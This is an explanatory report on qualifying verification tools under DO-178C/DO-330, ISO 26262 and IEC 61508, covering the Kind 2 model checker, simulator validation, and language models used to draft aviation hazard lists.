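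*Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (2017) describes how a team verified the part of a flight guidance system that decides which mode the system is in. The engineers had designed this part as a diagram of states and transitions. A program translated the diagram into Lustre, the language that the model checker Kind 2 reads, and the engineers translated the written requirements by hand. Kind 2 then checked whether the design met the requirements. An error in Kind 2 could hide a mistake but not insert one, and the team did not use the results to drop other checks, so Criterion 3 applied and the tool needed TQL-5.

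To qualify Kind 2 itself, the team wrote 111 operational requirements. These covered the Lustre features that the project used, the rejection of invalid input, and properties that the tool had to judge correctly as true or false. Because the team would verify the requirements by testing, it restricted them to part of the language and limited the input length. The tests revealed errors in Kind 2. The developers corrected some and planned to correct the rest.

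For the alternative, the researchers modified Kind 2 to output proofs and wrote a small program called Check-It to check them. The proofs needed two parts. The first shows that the property holds for Kind 2's internal version of the design. The second shows that another model checker, JKind, arrives at an equivalent internal version from the same input file, in case Kind 2 misread the file and proved something about a different design.

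| | Qualify Kind 2 | Qualify Check-It |
|---|---|---|
| Level | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Operational requirements | 111 | 82 |
| What the team must trust | The whole model checker and the solver it uses | 5,300 lines of checker code, 444 lines of proof rules, and the absence of identical defects in Kind 2 and JKind |
| Estimated effort | 100% | About 75% |
| After an upgrade of Kind 2 | Assess the changes and requalify as needed | Keep the same checker if the proof format has not changed |
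| Main difficulty | Writing requirements for a complex tool | Explaining the approach to certification experts |

A saving of 25% is small, considering how much simpler Check-It is. This is probably because TQL-5 doesn't require anyone to review the tool's code, so having less of it saves little. A small checker should save more at higher levels. Wagner and colleagues warn that tools from research groups may lack the development records that TQL-4 requires.

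They expected most avionics companies to prefer qualifying the model checker directly, because of the cost and the risk that an authority would not accept the less familiar argument. The comparison changes if the team upgrades often. If every new version of Kind 2 needed full requalification, three versions would take 300 units of effort, compared with 75 for one proof checker. Requalification usually takes less than that, but even if each one took half the effort, the total would be 200.

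Kind 2 and JKind are unlikely to share a coding error, because different teams wrote them in different programming languages. But Kind inspired JKind, and the two teams might have misunderstood the same detail of Lustre. The study left out the program that translated the diagram into Lustre. If that program made a mistake, both model checkers would read the same wrong file, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

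Checking a proof can also be slow. In Tinelli's early results, Kind 2 verified one small flight-control example in 14 seconds, and a solver checked the certificate in 0.2 seconds. For the largest example, verification took 56 minutes, generating the certificate took another 93 minutes, and checking it took almost three hours. To reduce proof size, Jakobs and Wehrheim removed unnecessary details from the proofs that another verification tool, CPAchecker, produced for 395 programs. This cut the stored information by about 60% on average and made checking 27% faster.

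### What makes a checker acceptable

DO-330 gives guidance on using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. The checker must cover the verification objectives a team claims, the two tools must be unlikely to share an error, and neither may be able to alter the other's output. Pothon adds that the tools should not share code libraries, and that even using the same programming language may be a problem, since a compiler fault could affect both. Wagner's team also considered what would happen if Kind 2 produced a damaged proof or none at all, and in either case Check-It reports an error.

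Pothon is less optimistic about checkers for code generators. One method uses two generators to write the same program and compares the results. Another uses a second tool to turn the code back into a design diagram, which a checker compares with the original. Neither comparison covers every objective for the code. A checker's requirements may also be harder to write than a generator's, because they must cover every way the code could be wrong. Check-It avoided this difficulty because every valid proof step must follow one of a fixed set of rules. Pothon judges the benefits of using two different tools to be "generally very low", with some exceptions such as configuration files.

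Sources also disagree about whether comparing the outputs of two unqualified tools can replace qualification. Lawford observed that, read literally, DO-330 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 seem to require no qualification if a team uses two tools to answer the same question and compares the results. Pothon argues that unqualified tools earn no credit, even in pairs, because agreement between two tools does not verify their output. Pothon's analysis is more detailed than Lawford's slides, which Lawford described as preliminary. However, Pothon reports that some projects have been allowed to use two unqualified file-comparison programs, which are so common that a few qualification tests would be unlikely to reveal anything new.

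### Two different tools on one problem

Agreement between different tools can increase confidence in a result, whether or not it earns formal credit. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) compares a simulation with a model checker on a small drone's mission. The drone searches a 4 by 7 metre laboratory, picks up objects and carries them to a drop site. Its battery may run low, its gripper may release an object too early, or an actuator fault may force it to land.

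The simulation calculates the drone's movement in detail but covers only the missions that the team runs. The model checker, PRISM, considers every possible course of a much simpler mission, in which the drone moves from square to square on a grid. The simpler model leaves some details open. Gripping an object takes 0.01 seconds in the simulation, for example, but either zero or one second in PRISM. The result is therefore a range:

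| Result | Simulation (2,000 missions) | Range from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeds | 87.5% | 66.1% to 89.1% |
| Actuator fault | 3.35% | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Average mission time | 137.2 seconds | 101.3 to 223.7 seconds |

All three simulation results fall within the ranges. This is some evidence that the simpler model represents the mission's logic correctly, which the researchers wanted to check. But the ranges are wide, and any failure rate from 11% to 34% would have been consistent with PRISM's results.

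The simulation assumed a 1% chance of an actuator fault per minute. At that rate, missions averaging 137 seconds should have a fault about 2.3% of the time, or 46 times in 2,000. The simulation recorded 67 (3.35%), a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The explanation may be harmless, such as the way the program times its random draws, or an average that leaves out some missions. But both percentages fall within PRISM's wide range, so the comparison could not reveal the discrepancy.

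The two tools also share data, because Ireland and colleagues took the times and fault rates for PRISM from smaller simulations based on the same detailed model. If those numbers are wrong, both tools will be wrong in the same direction. The simulation assumes that the drone flies the same way with or without an object in its gripper, that it detects faults instantly, and that its camera works perfectly, so PRISM's numbers depend on these assumptions too. Agreement between the tools is therefore weak evidence that a real drone would succeed 87.5% of the time.

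Even a modest overlap between two tools removes most of the benefit of using both. Two tools that each miss 10% of unsafe designs, independently of each other, together miss only 1%. Now suppose that in 5% of unsafe designs the danger lies in an assumption that both tools share, so both always miss it. To reach 10% overall, each tool must miss about 5.3% of the others. The chance that both miss an unsafe design is then

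0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

which is more than five times the figure for independent tools. A third tool with the same assumption would reduce this only to about 5.0%. The team would do better to replace the shared data in one tool, for example by taking the climb rates of other aircraft from a different set of radar records.

### Sampling against real tests

Flight and road tests do not share a simulator's assumptions, which makes them the most independent check available. But they are expensive, so a team can usually check only a small sample of results this way.

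Suppose the cargo aircraft team flies 60 randomly chosen encounters, and the simulator predicts all of them well enough. If the simulator were wrong about 5% of encounters, the chance of 60 good predictions in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. In general, n good predictions in a row support an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters.

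An error rate well below 5% could still matter. Suppose the 92% reduction in risk, from 1,000 near collisions to 80, comes from 100,000 simulated encounters. If the simulator wrongly recorded 100 near collisions as safe, the true number would be 180, and the reduction would be only 82%. These errors affect one encounter in 1,000, so 60 random test flights would have a 94% chance of missing them all.

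The team is more likely to find errors if it chooses encounters in which an error would matter most, such as those in which the aircraft narrowly avoid a near collision, or those on which two simulators disagree. But a sample chosen this way no longer gives a fair estimate of how common errors are, so the team may want to fly some randomly chosen encounters as well.

Collecting data is cheaper for road vehicles, because a car can record its ordinary journeys and engineers can replay them in a simulator. But ordinary journeys contain few emergencies, so thousands of hours of good agreement between the simulator and motorway recordings is weak evidence of how well the simulator represents a child running into the road.

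### Human review

Engineers can review results that no program can judge. They may notice that an avoidance manoeuvre looks strange, or that a fault tree omits the weather. But the number of results makes this review slow. If the result checker marks 100,000 tests as passed and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The team would have to repeat much of it after each significant change to the software.

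Long reviews are also unreliable. If ten of the 100,000 results are wrong, the reviewer sees about 10,000 correct results for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay alert. Careful people miss discrepancies even in short documents. In the drone paper, the success rate is 87.5% in the table but almost 80% in the text beside it.

Human review works better on something small that affects many results. In the Kind 2 study, reviewers examined Check-It's rules for any that might allow a false proof, and the team turned their findings into extra tests. The rules are only 444 lines long, but every proof depends on them. Reviewers of the encounter simulator could likewise check the definition of a near collision and the code that counts near collisions, and leave the individual encounters to a program. When people do review individual results, a plausible wrong answer is less likely to persuade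 them if they work out what they expect before looking at the tool's answer.

### How ISO 26262 gives credit for detection

Under DO-178C, checking removes the need for qualification only if it covers every objective for the output. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also gives credit for partial checking. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* summarises the 2018 edition, which combines two ratings. LDRA sells test tools and qualification kits, so its advice on what to buy is not neutral.

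Tool impact is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection is the team's confidence that it will prevent or detect a malfunction and the resulting wrong output. It is TD1 if confidence is high, TD2 if it is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

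| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium confidence) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** (no possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** (possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The levels are numbered in the opposite order from aviation's, so a TCL1 tool needs no qualification and TCL3 is the most demanding level. For example, a code generator for a car's brakes has an impact of TI2 because a mistake could put a fault in the brakes. If the team tests the generated code thoroughly enough to be highly confident of finding any such fault, the detection rating is TD1, and the generator is TCL1 and needs no qualification. With medium confidence it would be TCL2, and with less it would be TCL3.

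At TCL2 and TCL3, the recommended methods also depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. For a TCL2 tool at ASIL A to C, the standard highly recommends relying on successful past use or evaluating how the maker developed the tool. At ASIL D, it highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard, and still recommends the other two methods. LDRA concludes that validation is the only choice at ASIL D, but the table it reproduces allows all four methods.

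IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has a simpler classification. T1 tools, such as text editors, have no effect on the finished program. T2 tools help test or verify the program and could miss an error. T3 tools, such as code generators, produce output that contributes to the program. For T2 and T3 tools, the team must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, and take appropriate measures. LDRA notes that the standard does not specify those measures, so the team must decide how much checking is enough.

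#### Why the standards rank tools differently

Lawford classified two tools under all three standards, assuming the most critical software and a typical development process. The first, QuantUM, generates fault trees from a model of a system's design. The second, the Tabular Expression Toolbox, lets engineers write requirements as tables. It can check the tables for gaps and overlaps and help turn them into code.

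| Tool and use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantUM, for fault trees | TQL-5 | TCL3 (TI2, TD3) | T2 |
| Toolbox, for checking tables | TQL-5 | TCL2 (TI2, probably TD2) | T2 |
| Toolbox, for generating code | TQL-1 | TCL1 (TI2, TD1) | T3 |

ISO 26262 ranks the tools in the reverse order of DO-178C. The code generator has the strictest level in aviation and needs no qualification for a car, while the fault-tree tool has the lowest level in aviation and the highest for a car. This is probably because developers normally test generated code in many ways, but few projects have a second check on a fault tree. DO-178C ranks tools mainly by the kind of harm they can do, and ISO 26262 mainly by the chance that someone will notice an error. These ratings are preliminary and come from one researcher. A project with weak testing could not justify TD1 for its code generator.

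QuantUM's place in the aviation column applies only if a team uses it for a DO-178C objective. The cargo aircraft team does not use its own fault-tree program for one. ISO 26262 applies its tool rules more widely, to system and hardware development as well as software, so a fault-tree program that supports a required safety activity would need a confidence level.

#### The encounter simulator under three standards

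ISO 26262 does not apply to aircraft, but suppose its rules covered the encounter simulator. The team uses the simulator to justify dropping other tests of Level B software. Its impact is TI2, because it could fail to reveal an error. The rest depends on how the team checks the results:

| Checks on the simulator's results | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | TQL-4 | TD3, so TCL3 | T2 |
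| A second simulator and some test flights, on a sample | TQL-4 | Perhaps TD2, so TCL2 | T2 |
| Independent checks of every result that would catch any serious malfunction | No qualification if the checks meet every objective for the output, otherwise TQL-4 | TD1, so TCL1 | T2 |

The checks with the second simulator and the test flights do not change the DO-178C level. Under ISO 26262, they reduce the qualification work. Under IEC 61508, they do not change the tool's class, but the team can count them among its measures against failure.

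If the team also used the simulator to train the avoidance software, the simulator's level would probably rise to TQL-2 under DO-178C and its class to T3 under IEC 61508. Its impact under ISO 26262 would still be TI2, because that rating covers both inserting an error and missing one. Its confidence level would rise only if the team's checks were less likely to catch the errors that matter in training.

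The weakness of the automotive method is that the developer has to judge what counts as high or medium confidence. The small program that recalculates distances from the simulator's log would almost certainly catch a miscounted near collision, which might justify TD1 for that error. But it would miss a coding error that makes every aircraft climb too slowly, which should be rated TD3 unless the team has another check. A single rating for the whole simulator should therefore reflect the serious malfunction that the team is least likely to detect. Even a well-founded TD1 covers only malfunctions of the tool. The simulator could still be TCL1 if the team gave it an encounter file in which other aircraft climb too slowly, because the tool would not have malfunctioned.

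## Tools that are themselves built with AI

If the encounter simulator miscounts near collisions, a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it. An error in a trained model can't be traced to a line of code in this way, because the model's outputs depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers write a fairly short program, and a training process changes the weights until the outputs resemble a set of examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights, so reviewers can't check them against a requirement.

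Safety teams are starting to consider using AI models as tools. The most obvious candidate is a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to write text and could draft a list of hazards in minutes. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included tools for safety analysis and certification support.

### DO-330 applied to a trained model

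Suppose the cargo aircraft team wants a language model to list the hazards of the collision-avoidance function. DO-178C would not require the team to qualify the model, for the same reason it does not cover the fault-tree program. The team could still try to follow DO-330, but some steps would work much better than others.

| DO-330 step | How well it works for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Declare the intended use and level | As well as for any other tool |
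| Ensure that the tool is deterministic | Possible with a fixed copy on the team's own computers, but often outside the team's control with an online service |
| Write operational requirements | Well for the form of the output, badly for its content |
| Verify the installed tool | Tests of the content give an error rate over a sample, not a pass or a fail |
| Validate the requirements | Still works, and matters more because the requirements leave more unsaid |
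| Review known problems | The developer can describe typical weaknesses but not the inputs that trigger them |
| Archive the qualified version | Works if the team holds the weights, but otherwise depends on the provider |
| Review the design and code (higher levels) | Covers the program that runs the model, not what the model has learned |
| Measure structural coverage (TQL-3 and above) | Reveals almost nothing |
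| Assess a new version | The team has to repeat all the tests |

Requirements are the hardest part of qualifying a hazard-analysis tool built with AI. The team can require each entry in the tool's hazard list to name a function, a failure and an effect, and a simple program can check this. The team also wants the list to include every serious hazard, but testing that would take a complete list, which would make the tool unnecessary.

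Structural coverage loses its value for a neural network, which performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single test can run almost every instruction in the program, so the team could reach full statement coverage without learning anything about how the tool handles other inputs.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can produce different hazard lists, and several runs together can find more hazards than one. Suppose a system has 40 hazards, and the model lists each of 30 in 70% of runs but never lists the other ten. One run finds 21 on average, while five runs together find nearly all of the 30. Even a hundred runs would not find the other ten. If the team defines the tool as five runs, each with a different fixed random seed, it can get most of this benefit and still get the same output every time.

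The provider of an online service may replace the model without changing its name or telling users. The team would then be using a tool it has never tested.

### Hazard scenarios from incident reports

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a task of this kind. Its tool, HaGen, uses confidential incident reports that pilots, controllers and others voluntarily send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The user picks an outcome, such as "flight crew took evasive action". The model produces a set of contributing factors, such as the weather, the light and the phase of flight, and a short story in which these factors lead to the outcome. HaGen also shows the analyst the most similar real reports for comparison.

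The researchers drew 10,000 reports at random, removed those with no recorded outcome, and set aside 1,993 of the remaining 9,964 as a test set. They tried three small models from 2024, with and without extra training on 1,000 reports, and with and without three real reports as examples in the instructions. Each of the 12 combinations produced 200 scenarios, 20 for each of ten outcomes. A scenario failed if it broke the required format, used a value not on the list, or had the wrong outcome.

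| Set-up | Llama 3.1 | Ministral | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no examples | 4% failed | 47% | 39% |
| No extra training, three examples | 13% | 23% | 43% |
| Extra training, no examples | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| Extra training, three examples | 12% | 81% | 81% |

Extra training meant to help Llama raised its failure rate from 4% to 97% when it was given no examples, mostly because the model produced the wrong outcome. Only the training had changed, not the instructions. This is a good reason to repeat every test when a provider releases a new version, even if the provider calls it an improvement.

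Mascia and colleagues report that examples raised the average share of valid scenarios by about 52%. Most of this gain comes from the specially trained Llama, whose failure rate fell from 97% to 12%. Without extra training, the average share rose only from 70% to 74%, and Llama did worse.

They still judged Llama with examples and no extra training to be the best set-up, because its scenarios were closer to real events. They measured this with the Jaccard distance:

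d = 1 − (factors in both events) / (different factors in the two events together)

If a scenario has four factors and a real report has five, and they share three, there are six different factors in total and the distance is 0.5. The researchers measured each scenario's distance to the nearest report in the test set. With examples, Llama's average fell from 0.80 to 0.54. If both events had 13 factors, a distance of 0.54 would mean they shared about eight. Part of the improvement may come from copying, since the model was given three real reports with the same outcome.

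On this measure, HaGen did about as well as six earlier methods that produce the factors but no story. All seven did better than random choice. The differences among them were not statistically significant, but this does not prove that they are equally good.

The failure rates also show that a test can establish little about rare or specific cases. The best set-up failed 26 times in 200, so its true failure rate is probably between 9% and 18%. For one outcome it failed 5 times in 20, so the true rate for that outcome could be from 9% to 49%. Newer and larger models would probably make fewer formatting mistakes, but a team would need just as many tests to confirm that.

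#### A score for plausibility

In a second version, HaGen+, an older search program called EVA chooses the factors and the language model only writes the story. This eliminates invalid sets of factors. The stories also vary less in how closely they resemble real reports, with the standard deviation of the similarity score falling from 0.12 to 0.02. This makes the results more predictable, but a team looking for unusual hazards might prefer more variety.

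EVA favours scenarios with a high plausibility score. For a scenario with p factors, the program takes every group of k factors and counts how many of these groups have occurred with the chosen outcome in at least one past report. If δₖ is that count and C(p, k) is the number of possible groups of k factors, the score is

π = Σ δₖ / C(p, k), for k from 1 to p

Suppose the factors are icing and darkness, and each has been reported with the outcome, but never both in the same report. Then δ₁ is 2, δ₂ is 0, and the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. A report of both factors with the outcome would raise the score to 2. The score ignores how often a factor or pair was reported, so one report counts as much as a thousand.

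The paper presents a second formula, which divides the sum of the counts by 2ᵖ − 1, as equivalent to the first, but the two give different results. In the paper's two-factor example, the first gives 1.5 and the second gives 0.67. The example is also impossible, because it includes a report with both factors and the outcome but none with the second factor and the outcome. These may only be errors in the write-up. But if the tool had to meet TQL-4, a reviewer should find such errors in the tool requirements. An analyst also cannot interpret a score without knowing which formula produced it.

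#### What the experiment leaves open

Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance to past incidents is a cautious test of realism, because a scenario can be plausible without ever having happened. They suggest that expert ratings would capture such scenarios. Neither measure would show how many of a system's hazards the tool finds, which a team most needs to know before relying on it.

The reports also under-represent the worst accidents, because they describe events that someone noticed and survived. The researchers left out the data on a second aircraft because events involving one are rare in the reports and they wanted to keep the instructions short. That makes sense for a general experiment, but it removes much of what the cargo aircraft team would need to study collisions. A score that depends on precedent is also least useful for a new kind of aircraft, which has few precedents.

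Mascia and colleagues present HaGen as an addition to the methods in ARP4761A, the guideline for aircraft safety assessment, rather than a replacement for them. They say that qualified analysts must review every scenario and classify its severity, and that HaGen's output earns no certification credit. Before an authority could formally accept it, someone would have to validate it on real certification projects, define the conditions in which it works, and monitor it for invented content and changes in performance. They also say that earlier work by Nouri and colleagues, who used language models as analysts in building safety cases for cars, does not cover finding the hazards.

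### When analysts review a model's list of hazards

Human review only partly solves these problems, because it works much better for wrong entries than for missing ones. Suppose the avoidance function has 50 hazards that the team should record. Analysts working alone would find 40, and the language model would find 35. The model also lists 25 false hazards, such as the failure of a part the aircraft does not have.

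The false entries mostly waste time. Analysts need about four hours to reject all 25, at ten minutes each. A greater risk is that they also reject some real ones. If they wrongly delete 1 in 20 of the 35 genuine entries, the team loses about two hazards, and these may be the unfamiliar ones, because those look most like mistakes.

The 15 missing hazards leave nothing on the page to review. How many the team recovers depends on how it works:

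| Way of working | Hazards missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Analysts write their own list without the model | 10 |
| Analysts only delete false entries from the model's list | 15 |
| Analysts review the model's list and notice 40% of what it omits | 9 |
| Analysts write their own list, then add the model's | 3, if the two miss hazards independently |

All these numbers are invented, and the table ignores genuine entries that analysts delete by mistake. The 40% allows for the possibility that a long, convincing list persuades analysts that little is missing. If they stayed as alert as when working alone, they would notice 80% of the omissions and the order would not matter. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

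The last row assumes that analysts and the language model miss hazards independently, which is doubtful because both learn from past accidents. If the model supplied only two of the ten hazards that the analysts missed, the team would still miss eight.

A team can make some omissions visible by structuring the hazard list. STPA, for example, defines four ways in which a command can be unsafe. If the avoidance function can give 12 commands, the team can draw a grid of 48 boxes and require each box to contain at least one hazard or a written reason for having none. A simple program can then find the empty boxes, but it cannot detect a second hazard missing from a box that already has one, or a command missing from the grid.

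The team could also estimate how many hazards the model misses by testing it on finished projects. If those projects had 200 known hazards and the model found 190, its true success rate on similar hazards would probably be between 91% and 98%. But people had already found these hazards, so the result is weak evidence about the hazards people tend to miss. A harder test would use only hazards that the original analysts overlooked and that came to light later, but the model's training data may include reports of them. A model that warns today about a false angle-of-attack reading in a system like MCAS might be repeating reports of the 737 MAX accidents, and might not find a similar problem in an unfamiliar design.

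### Learned simulators and AI-written code

A learned simulator predicts how aircraft, sensors or people will behave based on recorded examples instead of equations that engineers wrote. The encounter model for ACAS X already took its probabilities from radar records, but engineers could inspect that model to see, for example, which features affected the climb rate, which they usually cannot do with a large neural network.

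Credibility assessment suits learned simulators better than DO-330 does because it compares predictions with measurements, which works however the simulator makes its predictions. The team still has to keep the test flights out of the training data. It also has to define a validated range, which is harder when the model depends on hundreds of inputs than when it depends on speed, height and wind.

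In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA that ended in 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues looked for ways to judge whether training data are complete and representative. They identified more than 15 factors that affect the answer, and none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. No method was enough on its own for a whole problem. The methods helped structure the work, but their results were unclear and needed careful analysis by experts.

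A simulator trained on the American TCAS records might model pilots as ignoring more than a third of all warnings even in real emergencies, when they probably respond more often. It would match the recordings very well but be wrong about the most important encounters.

The requirements are not always hard to state. In one of the project's examples, a neural network had to reproduce the ACAS Xu tables. Each table entry gives the right answer, so a program can check the network's output against every entry. Only situations that fall between entries need further argument.

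AI-written code raises a different problem, because the finished tool may be an ordinary program that engineers can read and test. If a language model writes part of the optimiser, DO-330's rule for supporting tools would require the model to be qualified to TQL-2, like the optimiser, unless people or qualified tools fully verify the code. In practice they would have to verify it, because TQL-2 evidence for a language model would be hard to produce.

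This protection is weaker for the encounter simulator. TQL-4 does not include a code review, so a team could use AI-written code that no engineer has read. A human programmer at least has to think through the algorithm while writing it. The team would be wise to review the code anyway, especially the part that counts near collisions. It should also avoid having the same language model write both the code and the tests, because the same mistake could then appear in both.

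### The rules in December 2026

None of the main documents on AI in aviation is final yet, and most cover AI on board the aircraft or in air traffic control rather than engineering tools.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed in August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |
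| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of aviation systems that contain machine learning | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | Functional safety and AI in general | Still a draft in June 2026 |

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" separately from rulemaking and the Concept Paper in the agency's plan for 2024 to 2027. Issue 3 of the Concept Paper extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation with no human user present. EASA published Issue 3 on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August 2026. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed it as "Proposed Issue 3" in early December.

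NPA 2025-07 is closer to binding law. EASA wants to use it to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation and create a framework that could later extend to other areas of the industry. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it allows them only up to Level C. The cargo aircraft team could not use this first edition for its avoidance software, which is Level B. Training the software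 by trial and error in a simulator would also rule it out.

Outside aviation, the draft of ISO/IEC 22440 deals with tools directly, in an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, drew attention to the appendix in June 2026.

American research from 2026 concentrates on airborne software. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical Level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. The researchers base their safety argument on three "overarching properties": intent (the specified behaviour is what people need), correctness (the system behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything else it does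 causes no unacceptable harm). A tool team could use the same approach. For a hazard-listing model, intent would be the hardest property to show, because the team cannot specify the complete list it needs.

Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a simpler, more trustworthy system monitors the AI in flight and can take over. The same reasoning applies on the ground, where a qualified program can check each result of an AI tool.

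### Checks, statistics or a ban

EASA states in its conference paper that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA's rule is very close to the existing one in DO-178C.

Some AI output is easier to verify fully than others. When a language model suggests a statement that might help a model checker complete a proof, a small program can check the whole proof, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. With a list of hazards, analysts who have examined all 60 entries have verified what is on the list but not that it is complete. If the team relies on the list being complete, it is relying on something nobody has checked.

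For such uses, the team would need statistical evidence. This may not be a large departure from existing practice, because the committee behind DO-178C wanted checking tools to be at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. The team could give the same past projects to the model and to analysts who have not seen them, and compare how many hazards each misses. But the average miss rate would not distinguish minor hazards from catastrophic ones, and the result would apply only to that version of the model and to similar projects. The model would also have to find about 300 hazards without a miss to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%.

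A ban on AI-built tools at the higher software levels would be simpler. SAE International and EUROCAE defend their Level C limit on learned software as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions people cannot understand or track. The same caution makes sense for a tool that writes part of the airborne software, if nobody can verify its output. Otherwise a team could avoid the Level C limit by using a learned tool on the ground to produce the aircraft's table of manoeuvres.

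The case for a ban is much weaker when the tool only looks for hazards and the team keeps all its other methods. A model that finds three hazards the analysts missed is useful even if it overlooks 15 others, and a Level A project has the most to gain from those three. The main danger is that the team gradually stops doing its own analysis. After several projects in which the model's list contained everything the analysts had found, a manager might reasonably ask why they still write their own. Once they stop, the model replaces their work, and the team needs evidence of how much it misses.
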